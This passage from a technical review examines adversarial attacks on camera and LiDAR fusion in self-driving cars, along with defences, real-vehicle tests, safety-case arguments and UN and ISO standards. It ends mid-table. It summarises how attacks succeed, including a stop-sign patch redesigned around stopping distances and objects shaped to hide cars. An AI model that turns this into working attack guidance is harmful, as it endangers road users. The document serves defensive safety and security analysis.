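The module has learned to flag missing laser points, not false images, so when a patch fools only the camera and leaves the point cloud intact, $T$ is 1 everywhere. Repairing before fusion looks more promising against a camera attack, because the camera's features are still separate then.

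Nobody tested these three 2026 designs against attacks. The experiments covered weather, poor light, missing data and, in some cases, misaligned sensors, none of which adapts to the defence. Good results under these conditions could be a misleading guide to how well a detector resists attack. With all six camera images blank, Dong and colleagues' baseline, BEVFusion without the repair module, still had an mAP of 0.626, compared with 0.692 normally. The road patch described earlier did far more damage to the same type of detector, though in a test on a single scene.

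Accuracy on normal data is an even weaker guide to robustness. *MSC-Bench* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six fused detectors under 16 kinds of sensor corruption. Is-Fusion, the most accurate on normal data, kept 62.1% of its detection score on average, while the slightly less accurate CMT kept 67.2%. Faults in both sensors at once often did far more damage than a fault in one.

To test a repair or weighting step properly, researchers would give the attacker full access to the system and include that step when calculating the gradient. If the attack has to lower the pedestrian's score while keeping the router's weight on the camera high, it may need a larger patch or fail more often, which would be evidence that the step offers real protection.

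### What a certificate guarantees

Defences that look strong in tests often fail against attacks designed specifically to defeat them. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which this happened and names adversarial training as an exception. A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the result.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, provide one for detectors that fuse camera and LiDAR data. Their method runs the detector on many copies of the same scene, each with different random noise added to the image and the point cloud, and takes the median score. A small perturbation only slightly changes the range of noisy copies the detector is likely to receive, which limits how far the median can move. Under attack, it can't fall below the $q$-th quantile of the scores without an attack, where

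$$q = \Phi\left(-\sqrt{\frac{M_I^2}{\sigma_I^2}+\frac{M_L^2}{\sigma_L^2}}\right)$$

Here $M_I$ and $M_L$ are the sizes of the changes to the image and the point cloud, $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_L$ are the noise levels, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two ratios are 0.6 and 0.8, the square root is 1 and $q$ is 0.16. If a pedestrian scores above 0.8 in at least 84% of noisy runs without an attack, the median score under an attack of this size is then certain to be at least 0.8. Under the formula, changes to the two sensors count toward a single limit.

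Huang and colleagues used this to certify detection of a car ahead when an adversary can choose the car's angle or distance. Turning a car changes too many pixels for one calculation to cover, so they divided a range of 30 degrees either way into 600 steps and ran 1,000 noisy samples for each step. The table shows the share of 62 simulated scenes in which detection was guaranteed over that whole range.

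| Detector | Sensors | Score guaranteed above 0.8 | IoU guaranteed above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.81% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.00% | 53.23% |
| Focals Conv | Both | 100% | 0% |

Fusion improved the guarantees, but unevenly. Focals Conv was guaranteed to report the car in every scene but had no guarantee of placing its box correctly. CLOCs, which merges finished detections, was the only one with any guarantee for its boxes across the full range.

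The added noise can make detection worse. At the worst angle within 20 degrees, ordinary CLOCs detected the car in every scene and the noisy version in only half. At 30 degrees, the noisy version did better, at 50% against 3%. The images were only 64 by 87 pixels. The guarantee doesn't cover patches. It holds with 95% statistical confidence and depends on an assumption about how the sensor data change within each small step, which the researchers checked by experiment.

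Wang, Fu and colleagues defend against arbitrary changes to a small number of pixels. Their method labels each pixel as road or not road, using a colour image and a LiDAR depth image. It makes 100 predictions, each from a small random selection of pixels, and takes a majority vote. If the attacker has altered only a few pixels, most selections contain none of them, so most votes can't change.

The protection is strong in principle and tiny in practice. Each image has 465,750 pixels, and the standard setting keeps 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels per vote. With $r$ altered colour pixels and correct depth data, the chance that a selection avoids all of them is about

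$$\left(1-\frac{9{,}000}{465{,}750}\right)^{r}$$

Even a unanimous vote loses its guarantee once the chance that a vote's sample contains no altered pixels falls below one half, which happens at about 35 altered pixels. A patch one metre square, seen from 25 metres with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, covers 1,600 pixels. Using fewer camera pixels per vote would raise the limit, and the paper recommends sampling less from whichever sensor is easier to attack, but predictions from too few pixels are inaccurate.

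Speed is another obstacle to using either method while driving. Dong and colleagues measured 71 milliseconds for one run of BEVFusion, so 100 runs in sequence would take about seven seconds. Running them in parallel would take less time but much more hardware.

### Choosing between them

| Option | Attack covered | Evidence | Cost | Tested against an attacker who knows the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
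| Adversarial training with denoising (Tu) | An object on a car's roof | Hidden cars fell from 43.15% to 3.57%, false cars from 11.77% to 7.53% | Average precision fell by 0.007; slow training | Unclear |
| Adversarial training (Wang, Wu) | Small changes to pixels or laser points | Slight gains when training covers both sensors, frequent losses when it covers one | mAP fell from 0.361 to 0.200 in one case | Yes |
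| Separating and reweighting features (Ding) | None; tested on corruption | Share of mAP kept rose from 77.4% to 81.7% | Little extra computation | No |
| Repair before fusion (Thai) | None; tested on corruption | Average precision rose from 0.737 to 0.770 | Running time rose from 43.5 to 47.0 ms | No |
| Repair after fusion (Dong) | None; tested on corruption | mAP in low light rose from 0.588 to 0.632 | 8.1% more running time | No |
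| Certified detection (Huang) | The angle or distance of the car ahead | CLOCs certain to report the car in half of scenes at up to 30 degrees | Many noisy runs; lower detection at small angles | Guarantee covers any attacker within the limit |
| Certified road labels (Wang, Fu) | A few altered pixels | At most about 35 colour pixels in the standard setting | 100 runs per image, each using about 2% of colour pixels | Guarantee covers any attacker within the limit |

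Adversarial training is the best-supported defense against the printed patches and shaped objects described so far, provided that the training attacks are physically plausible and alter both sensors' data. Before relying on it, engineers should freeze the trained detector and have someone design new objects to fool it, including types left out of training, such as a patch on the road or a reshaped traffic cone. The repair modules are lightweight enough to be worth adding just to handle snow and darkness, but they shouldn't count as a security measure until someone has tested them against attacks.

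## Do the laboratory results hold on a moving vehicle?

Frame-by-frame success rates poorly predict how a moving car will behave. Stop-sign patches that fooled a camera detector in up to 71% of frames never made a simulated car run the sign, and most of the patches that researchers tried on commercial cars had no effect. Conversely, on a real test car, some disturbances that barely changed the detector's output still caused the drive to fail.

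### From one missed frame to a crash

Suppose a van has an adversarial patch on it, and a car processing ten frames per second approaches it at 50 kilometres per hour. The car moves 1.4 metres between frames, so the patch looks larger in each new frame and the viewing angle changes. A patch that works at 30 metres may fail at 15 metres.

An attack has to work over several frames, because tracking software links detections over time and carries an object through short gaps. With settings taken from Apollo, a tracker starts following an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. For the attack to cause a collision, the planning software must then choose a path that conflicts with the missing object, too late for a correction. Many cars also have automatic emergency braking that relies on radar, which a patch made for cameras does not affect.

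How much the extra frames help depends on whether the misses are independent. If a detector misses the van in 60% of frames and each frame is a fresh draw, the chance of missing it in ten frames running is

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. If instead the patch either works for a whole approach or fails for a whole approach, the same 60% miss rate gives a 60% chance of ten misses. In between, if each miss has a 95% chance of leading to another, the figure is $0.6 \times 0.95^{9}$, or 38%.

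Physical objects are closer to the persistent case. The pattern on the van is the same in every frame, and at 30 metres another 1.4 metres of travel makes it look only about 5% larger. Sensor noise changes from frame to frame, but it isn't the main cause of the error.

An attack may also succeed with fewer than ten misses. Even if misses were independent from frame to frame, a tracker that drops objects after six straight misses would lose the van at some point in 12% of approaches, though it could start tracking it again.

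### A 71% success rate and no missed stops

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from detectors also make a car run them. They printed signs carrying published attacks, filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away, and recorded how often each detector missed them. They then simulated a car that missed signs at those rates and had a tracker, a planner from Apollo and ordinary speed and steering controllers. Five attacks had average success rates of 5% to 71% against the detectors, but none made the car pass the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

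The 71% average overstates the attack's effect because it counts every miss beyond 20 metres as a success, although the detector, YOLOv2, never found even an ordinary stop sign at that range. By the same calculation, YOLOv2 missed the ordinary sign 66% of the time.

The YOLOv5 results show the distances at which a missed detection could affect whether the car stopped. The researchers redesigned the patch to focus on those distances.

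| Distance to sign | Ordinary sign missed | Original patch | Redesigned patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 metres | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15 to 20 metres | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20 to 25 metres | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25 to 30 metres | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30 to 35 metres | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |

At 35 miles per hour, the car needs about 20 metres to stop. The original patch worked well at distances beyond 30 metres, but as the car got closer, the detector found the sign in time for it to stop. The redesigned patch kept the sign hidden until it was too late to stop, and the car ran the sign in all ten runs at 35 miles per hour and in eight of ten at 30. At 25, the car ran the sign in only one of ten runs, and only after a further change to the patch.

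The study therefore doesn't show that these attacks are harmless. In simulation, the original adversarial T-shirt led to pedestrian collisions in 47% of runs, and the researchers' redesigned version led to collisions in 82%. The simulation also drew misses at random within each distance range, which is close to treating them as independent, so it probably underestimates the risk of collision. All of these detectors used only cameras, so a LiDAR might have prevented some of the failures.

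Newer driving software often plans a path directly from sensor data, without the separate tracker that protected the car in many of these runs. On recorded driving logs, *Off the Rails* (2026) reports a collision rate of 13.6% with one fixed patch, compared with 38.4% when the attacker could alter the pixels of each frame separately. *AD$^2$* (2026) reports very limited research on attacks against such systems in settings where the car's reactions change what it sees next.

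### How far each attack has got

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones. For each type of attack, they traced the steps from the first sensor error to a physical effect and noted what each step requires. For example, a hidden object must stay hidden over many frames and be close to the car's path, and a false signal must dominate the fusion step. The sequence they traced from a camera patch to a collision holds only for a car that detects objects by camera alone.

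Those chains are expert judgements, so one can end in "collision" even if nobody observed a collision. The review includes 59 attacks on detection or localisation. Researchers had tested only four of them against sensor fusion, so the effect of most of the others on a car with several sensors is an assumption.

The experiments covered so far reached quite different stages.

| Attack | Furthest effect observed | Where |
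|---|---|---|
| Road patch against a fused detector | Lower scores for pedestrians | New photographs with old LiDAR data |
| Traffic cone reshaped to fool both sensors | Crash | Simulator; the printed cone only fooled detectors |
| Objects that hide a car from camera, LiDAR and radar | All three detectors missed the car | Full-size road test |
| Pattern that misleads stereo cameras | Emergency braking | Real vehicle |
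| Mirror that creates a LiDAR phantom | Car stopped | Road test at 8 kilometres per hour |

In the two cases where a real vehicle reacted, the attack made it brake for a false hazard. The attacks that hid something were tested only on the detector or in a simulator, probably in part because a false stop at low speed is much easier to test safely than a missed pedestrian. None of these experiments drove a real car with a fused detector up to an adversarial patch, so how a car responds when an attack passes from the camera to the fused output remains unmeasured.

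Another test, using only LiDAR, shows that an attack's effect can depend heavily on the software after the detector. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, put objects around a parked car to distort the box the detector drew around it. The test car's prediction software then predicted that the parked car would pull out, and its planner called for sudden braking. Objects in random positions also caused a wrong prediction, but a harmless one. An arrangement that worked at one speed failed at another until the researchers designed for a range of speeds.

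Zhang, Luo and colleagues' final method reached a collision rate of up to 63% on nuScenes, but nuScenes is recorded data, so no real cars could collide. The researchers also point out that Apollo makes no prediction for an object that isn't moving fast enough, so the same attack might have no effect on Apollo.

The software that runs after detection can make an error worse as well as filter it out. In a demonstration on nuScenes data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's history, and the software stopped predicting where the car would go. They inserted the wrong label directly, so the demonstration doesn't show how easily a patch could produce it.

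### Why a printed shape loses some of its effect

An attacker who optimises a shape for LiDAR adjusts the corners of a mesh, but a real laser rarely lands on those corners. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *AE-Morpher*, identify this as a main reason why printed objects disappoint. If neighbouring beams are an angle $\alpha$ apart, the gap between their points at distance $d$ is roughly

$$g = d\,\tan\alpha$$

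LiDAR beams set 0.2 degrees apart are 17.5 centimetres apart at 50 metres. Some car LiDARs have a vertical spacing of two degrees, which leaves 52 centimetres between beams at 15 metres. Small bumps fall between the beams, and when the car moves slightly, the beams hit different parts of an uneven surface.

The researchers started with 200 objects for each of two LiDAR-only detectors, all of which hid a car at 15 metres when the detector received their ideal points. They then scanned the objects with a simulated LiDAR, rebuilt them with flat surfaces that return similar points wherever the beams land, and repeated the test.

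| Objects that still hid the car | PointPillars, 15 m | PointPillars, 16 m | PointRCNN, 15 m | PointRCNN, 16 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shapes | 46.0% | 34.5% | 58.0% | 44.5% |
| Flat surfaces | 84.0% | 41.0% | 80.0% | 50.5% |

About half of the original objects stopped working when a simulated sensor scanned them. Flat surfaces restored much of the lost effectiveness at the distance the objects were designed for, but one extra metre removed most of that gain. In this experiment, distance mattered at least as much as the quality of the object.

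Some of the effect survived on a real sensor. As the researchers slowly moved a LiDAR towards a parked car from 12 metres away, PointPillars missed the car in 71.4% of frames with the adversarial object present, and in none when a plain piece of cardboard replaced it. That control makes this one of the better physical results. However, the researchers ran the detector on recorded scans, without a tracker or brakes, and the 71.4% figure doesn't show whether the misses came at the distances that matter for stopping.

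### When other researchers repeat an attack

Physical-object attacks on LiDAR are hard to reproduce. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* attributes this to a shortage of shared code and differences in hardware and test set-ups. Intensity is a particular problem because its values vary so much between LiDARs that detectors trained on different datasets may learn different patterns. The paper avoids this problem by setting every intensity to zero, which makes comparisons fairer but less representative of real sensors.

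Its common protocol puts an object on a car's roof and measures the proportional drop in average precision. On KITTI, optimised shapes caused clearly larger drops than a plain sphere on all five LiDAR-only detectors, including PV-RCNN, where the best shape caused a drop of 32% and the sphere 22%. On simulator data, the same shapes lost this advantage on three of the five. The sphere lowered PV-RCNN's precision by 41%, slightly more than any optimised shape did. Much of what looks like a transferable attack may therefore be lower accuracy on any car with something on its roof, as Abdelfattah and colleagues also suspected.

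The paper's only evidence from a real sensor is one demonstration with a 3D-printed object on a small car, and it reports no success rate. The demonstration supports the claim that a simulated shape can work after printing, but it isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

### Recorded data compared with a real car

Researchers usually test detectors on recorded data, where a mistake can't change what the car sees next. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked how well such tests predict real driving. They collected 72 simulated disturbances, including noise, blur, snow and missing laser points, and applied them first to recordings. They then applied those that ran fast enough to the live sensor data of a full-size car driving at 20 kilometres per hour on a public street with parked vehicles.

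The car ran two systems, one that steered directly from camera images and one that detected obstacles by LiDAR. For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering error on recordings and failure on the road was 0.56, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. For LiDAR, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40. None of the five disturbances that looked worst for the camera on recordings were among the five that caused the most failures on the road. For LiDAR, two of the five were.

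Two LiDAR results show that the average detection rate on recordings can be a poor guide to how the car will drive. Randomly thinning the point cloud left only 74% of the usual detections, yet the car completed the route at the highest severity. Impulse noise left 96%, but the car failed at all three severities. The researchers noticed that detected vehicles briefly vanished and reappeared during the drives. This flickering doesn't show up in an average, but it may have kept the planner from settling on a path.

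The 119 drives covered dozens of disturbances on one street, so some individual outcomes may be due to luck. The disturbances were not adversarial, and neither system fused camera and LiDAR data. Still, the weak correlations are a good reason not to treat a score from recorded data as an upper limit on the danger. A patch that lowers mAP only slightly could be dangerous if it makes the detection of one nearby object flicker.

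### Tests on commercial cars

Most of the evidence from cars on sale concerns traffic sign recognition. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful physical attack on a commercial traffic sign recognition system. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran a much broader test on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs, designed them against two public detectors, and drove each car past the printed attacks.

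Of 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, worked in all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer between models.

Part of the explanation may be memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, and kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had passed its location. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. To create a false sign, it has to succeed only once. If there are five independent moments and the attack has a 50% chance at each, then

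$$P(\text{hide}) = 0.5^5 \approx 3\%, \qquad P(\text{create}) = 1 - 0.5^5 \approx 97\%$$

The same reasoning may apply to any software that keeps objects in memory. If so, phantoms would be easier to produce than disappearances. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one vulnerable car had it and the one car without it resisted all six attacks the researchers tried.

The researchers also tried each combination only three times. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three attempts in about 6% of cases, so zero successes don't prove that a car is safe. The cars drove at 5 miles per hour in bright sunshine, and the researchers judged success by the sign shown to the driver. The overall result is still strong evidence that a patch designed on a public model usually won't work on an unfamiliar commercial one, and that when it does, it may work reliably.

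None of these tests involved LiDAR. Outside researchers can rent an ordinary car and watch its dashboard, but they would find it much harder to run controlled trials on a robotaxi that fuses camera and LiDAR data. How commercial fused detectors respond to adversarial patches is therefore still not publicly known.

### What a lack of reported attacks would show

Researchers staged all the attacks described above, so the experiments can't show whether anyone has used one against a car on a public road. A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that none had happened, because a successful attack can look like an ordinary perception failure. To tell the two apart, investigators would need the raw images and point clouds, and probably the object itself, which the attacker could have removed.

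Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles and its operator recognises no attacks. If the operator would recognise every attack, the true rate is very probably below 3 attacks in 200 million miles, or one per 67 million miles. If it would recognise only one attack in a hundred, the true rate could be as high as one per 670,000 miles.

Even if no attacks had occurred, we would still know little about how well the cars resist them. Attacks may not work, or nobody may have had a reason to try them because blocking the road with an ordinary object is easier. Only deliberate tests on the complete vehicle can show which explanation is right.

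## How should the safety argument for multi-sensor perception change?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a car with cameras and LiDAR, manufacturers should measure how often both sensors miss the same obstacle. Safety cases often argue that this will almost never happen because each sensor rarely misses an obstacle. Manufacturers also need a separate argument about deliberate attacks, because average performance in ordinary driving can't show how a car will handle an object designed to fool it.

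### What the independence argument assumes

A channel is a sensor plus the software that turns its data into a list of objects. Suppose a camera channel misses 1% of obstacles and a LiDAR channel also misses 1%. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same obstacle is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or 0.01%. Without independence, the joint rate could be anything from 0, if the channels never miss the same obstacle, to 1%, if they always do. At 1%, the second sensor adds nothing. Measuring each channel separately, even very accurately, can't show where in that range a car lies.

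The argument has four other premises besides independence, and any of the five can fail.

| Premise | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each channel can find the obstacle alone | The obstacle is too small or distant for one sensor | A LiDAR-only detector found 60% of labelled objects in nuScenes |
| A false input to one sensor leaves the other channel's output unchanged | The software merges the data before detecting objects | A road patch that altered only the image cut a fused detector's mAP from 0.824 to 0.353 |
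| The channels miss obstacles independently | One object hides from both | Separate detectors both missed a reshaped traffic cone in all 100 simulated scenes |
| The car brakes if either channel reports an obstacle | The software requires both to agree | Requiring agreement would cut the share of real objects found from 68.8% to 37.8% |
| Test encounters resemble those on the road | Someone chooses the object and the place | A patch redesigned for stopping distances made a simulated car run a stop sign in ten of ten runs |

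Camera and LiDAR misses can be correlated even without an attacker. In Cao, Jaber and colleagues' nuScenes results, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects within 10 metres and the LiDAR detector missed 15.6%. If those misses were independent, 2.9% of the objects would have been missed by both detectors. The figure was 5.2%, almost twice as high. For cars at all distances, independence predicts that both detectors would miss 12%, but they missed 23%.

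Much of this probably comes from objects that are hard for any sensor to see, such as a car mostly hidden behind a van. These were also research detectors, which miss far more than a commercial system should. Multiplying the sensors' miss rates is still unjustified, because objects that are hard for both sensors to detect are one of the main reasons their misses coincide.

### One unusual object in a thousand

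Suppose the two channels really are independent for ordinary obstacles, but one encounter in 1,000 involves an object that hides from both 60% of the time. These numbers are invented. The joint miss rate becomes

$$0.999 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.6 \approx 0.0007$$

or 0.07%, about seven times the original figure. Separate tests would barely register the change, because each channel's own miss rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.06%. The correlation between the channels' misses would be about 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always coincide.

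This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail together. Fog, a dirty window in front of both sensors or a faulty shared power supply could do the same. Training data can be a less obvious common cause, since the people who labelled KITTI's point clouds probably looked at camera images too.

Joint testing needs more data than separate testing, but not an impossible amount at these rates. If a channel detects all 300 randomly chosen obstacles, testers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. Showing directly that the joint rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 obstacles with no joint misses. In the invented case, 30,000 encounters would produce about 21 joint misses instead of 3, so the test would expose the problem.

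However, the test would find nothing if someone made the object after the car went on sale, as is normal with an attack.

### Attackers choose the encounter

The 0.07% figure is an average over all encounters, but an attacker can choose what a car encounters. If someone puts the object on a street where 500 of these cars pass in a day, about 300 of them will miss it with both channels. If the channels failed independently, with a joint miss rate of 0.01%, the fleet would need three million ordinary encounters to produce that many joint misses.

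Cars in a fleet also tend to run the same software, so an object that fools one will probably fool others. This matters more as fleets grow. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast of up to three million robotaxis by 2035.

A better measure of security is how often the car fails when a particular kind of attacker does their best. The safety case has to specify what that attacker knows, what they can make and how much time they have. Multiplying this failure rate by a guess at how often attacks happen would be a mistake, because a small enough guess makes any weakness look negligible. The guess could also suddenly become too low if someone published a working design for an attack.

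### A fused detector is one component with two inputs

A fused detector produces a single list of objects, so a safety case should treat it as one component. If it misses a pedestrian, the car has no second list to fall back on. The pedestrian may still be plainly visible in the LiDAR data, but that doesn't help unless other software searches that data for people.

Suppose an attack through the camera works 30% of the time and an attack through the LiDAR works 10% of the time. With two separate channels and a car that brakes for either, the attacker needs both to work. If the attacks succeed independently, that happens 3% of the time. With a fused detector that fails whenever either input is corrupted, the chance that at least one attack works is

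$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.37$$

or 37%. Real fused detectors usually fall somewhere between these extremes, because correct data from one sensor often gives some protection. But the direction of the effect can reverse, and adding a sensor can then give an attacker another way in. Khan and colleagues describe fusion logic as a new dependency that can turn the redundancy mechanism into a point of failure. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers on robots and other physical AI systems, list fragile sensor fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

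Fused detectors are still more accurate in normal driving, where most injuries will happen or be prevented. A sensible compromise is to keep them and add a simpler LiDAR-only channel that can brake for anything solid in the car's path. This channel doesn't need to distinguish a pedestrian from a signpost, so it can work at short range without the camera's help.

The extra channel counts as independent only if its output reaches the brakes without passing through the fused detector. It will also add false stops. If each channel wrongly signals a stop once in 10,000 hours, and the errors rarely coincide, a car that brakes when either one signals will stop wrongly about twice in that time. A mirror that creates a LiDAR phantom could then be enough to stop the car. Limiting the channel to objects within stopping distance would reduce false stops, but the car would brake later and harder when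 the fused detector has missed something.

Separate channels also do nothing against an object that fools both, so a safety case still needs evidence about joint attacks.

### Mobileye, Waymo and Tesla

Of the three companies, Mobileye makes the clearest case for separate channels. It has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and LiDAR alone. The combined car is built around the camera subsystem, and the radar and LiDAR subsystem adds safety. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* explains that each subsystem builds its own model of the surroundings and passes it separately through the company's rules for keeping a safe distance. This design is close to what the independence argument requires.

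Mobileye's camera subsystem also finds vehicles in two ways, by recognising their appearance and by triangulating between cameras. A patch that defeats the recognition network may not change the triangulated distance, though patterns have shifted the distances measured by a commercial stereo camera by up to 20 metres.

The weaker part of Mobileye's case is its estimate of how much testing separate channels would save. Mobileye estimates that validating a system with early fusion would take hundreds of millions of hours of data for each software update, compared with tens of thousands for a separate channel. This comparison assumes that the channels fail independently. If two independent channels each failed in one hour out of 10,000, they would fail in the same hour once in 100 million. But if just 1% of each channel's failures were shared, joint failures would happen about once in a million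 hours, a hundred times as often.

Showing directly that joint failures occur less than once in 100 million hours would take about 300 million hours of driving without a joint failure. The smaller dataset is sufficient only if the sensors fail independently, and it is too small to confirm that they do. Mobileye can draw on billions of miles of data from customers' driver-assistance systems, but cars without LiDAR can't contribute to a count of joint misses. Physical reasoning about why the sensors fail differently is still evidence, but it can't support a precise factor of 10,000.

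Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, argues that a car with separate channels can keep driving safely if one fails, while a car with early fusion has to stop. This is an advantage when the car detects that a channel has failed, but a channel under attack keeps producing wrong output with high confidence.

Waymo's position is easier to defend as a claim about ordinary driving, where it has a very large record of driverless miles. Its encoder merges the sensors' data, so the sensors are probably not fully separate channels. How much Waymo's independent trajectory check helps when a pedestrian is hidden from the encoder depends on whether the check detects objects itself. If it uses the encoder's list of objects, it could approve a path through someone the encoder missed.

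Tesla avoids the question by using only cameras. This has some merit as a safety argument, because the car never has to resolve a conflict between a camera and a LiDAR, and nobody can claim credit for redundancy the car doesn't have. The manufacturer can also concentrate all its testing on one kind of sensor. However, nothing on the car measures distance independently of the images. Simulated patches reduced one camera-only detector's mAP to 0.00, while a fused detector kept some accuracy under the camera attack.

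Weißenberg (2026), in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, an article for German engineers, says that neither camera-only systems nor sensor fusion reliably recognises unusual situations. An adversarial object is an unusual situation created on purpose, so the number of sensors in a car is not enough evidence that the car is safe.

### How the safety and security standards divide the problem

Car makers work with several overlapping standards. None of the five below is mainly about adversarial inputs, and an attack on perception can easily end up outside the scope of all of them.

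| Standard | Subject | How it applies to an adversarial object |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electronics | Requires an analysis of dependent failures where a design relies on independent elements, but a camera that accurately films a patch has not malfunctioned |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from the limits of a system that works as designed | Fits the detector's weakness well, but leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards |
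| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | Deals with wrong outputs from trained models, so it is closest to the detector itself |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering over a vehicle's life | Its risk analysis can include an adversarial object if the manufacturer puts one in |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Provides a place to bring the safety and security arguments together |

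A safety team could reasonably treat a printed patch as a security matter, while the security team treats it as a perception problem because nobody has broken into the car. A company can prevent both teams from leaving the problem to the other by making one named person responsible for attacks on perception. That person should also check that the dependent-failure analysis covers the objects the sensors detect as well as the electronics they share.

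The main UN cybersecurity rule for vehicles, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), has the same gap. It doesn't mention adversarial inputs to perception models or attacks that cross between sensors. It defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to "electrical or electronic components", and a patch on the road doesn't tamper with any of these.

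The closest entries in its annex of threats are interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The example given for manipulation is a magnet used to tamper with a gearbox sensor. The mitigation for this is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which would not help against an adversarial traffic cone.

The annex also suggests correlating data from different sources to counter sensor manipulation. Like comparing a camera with a LiDAR, this would miss joint attacks, and for the same reason. The suggestion appears alongside threats such as falsified mileage, so it was probably written with simpler attacks in mind.

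The regulation's general duties are broader than its list. A manufacturer has to consider "any other relevant risk", and after more than a decade of published attacks on image recognition, it would be hard to argue that adversarial objects are irrelevant to a self-driving car. The manufacturer also has to consider how the vehicle's elements interact, and to find another mitigation if a listed one isn't sufficient. It has to test its security measures before approval, monitor vehicles continually afterwards and report at least once a year.

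Still, the list matters because an approval authority must refuse a vehicle if the manufacturer failed to consider a listed threat, while an unlisted one leaves more room for argument. Adding an entry for objects or films that cause errors in perception software, through one sensor or several, would be a small change. Recent work on the list has addressed other risks. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle rules, describes a British proposal from April about operator risks. The threats it lists concern messages, code and access to vehicle systems.

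### UN rules for automated driving in late 2026

The UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules have two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 covers countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 covers members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States, and each member decides how to bring it into national law.

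Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will take effect after six months, around the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

Both versions depend heavily on safety cases. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), a law firm's summary, says that a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and create no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must support their claim to meet this standard with simulation, track tests and real-world data, then monitor the system after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods.

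Neither Gardner's summary nor the outline in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, mentions adversarial inputs, though the broad duty to avoid unreasonable risk could cover them. The rules are also technology-neutral, so they don't require a manufacturer to fit LiDAR or keep its channels separate. Whoever assesses the safety case therefore has to ask whether joint test data support a claim of redundancy.

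Proposed guidance on the rules is less encouraging. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a change that would require manufacturers to report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit (one of the car's onboard computers), but a patch that fools the detector while every computer works normally might not count as such a threat.

There is time to fix this, because a working group starts the second phase of the rules on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to propose amendments, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Its work list includes safety cases and "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to choosing a path. Japan has raised concerns that such models make it hard to see how the car reached a decision or to find the cause of an accident. These models also make it harder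 to identify separate perception channels.

The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through a manufacturer's internal processes, without AI tests for specific products or renewed approval when a model changes. That would save a lot of paperwork, but it fits poorly with the evidence on attacks. The same attack method can work well on one fused detector and hardly at all on another, as with the reshaped traffic cones, so results for an old model may reveal little about its replacement. Manufacturers should at least repeat their attack tests after each significant update, even if regulators don't require a new approval.

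In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and accepting comments until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists the possible chapters, and none has cybersecurity or deliberate attacks in its title. Attack tests would fit in either the chapter on safety cases or the one on advanced testing.

### Evidence a safety case should contain

A useful safety case would break the claim of redundancy into parts that someone could disprove. The table gives a possible set.

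| Claim | Evidence | What would count against it |
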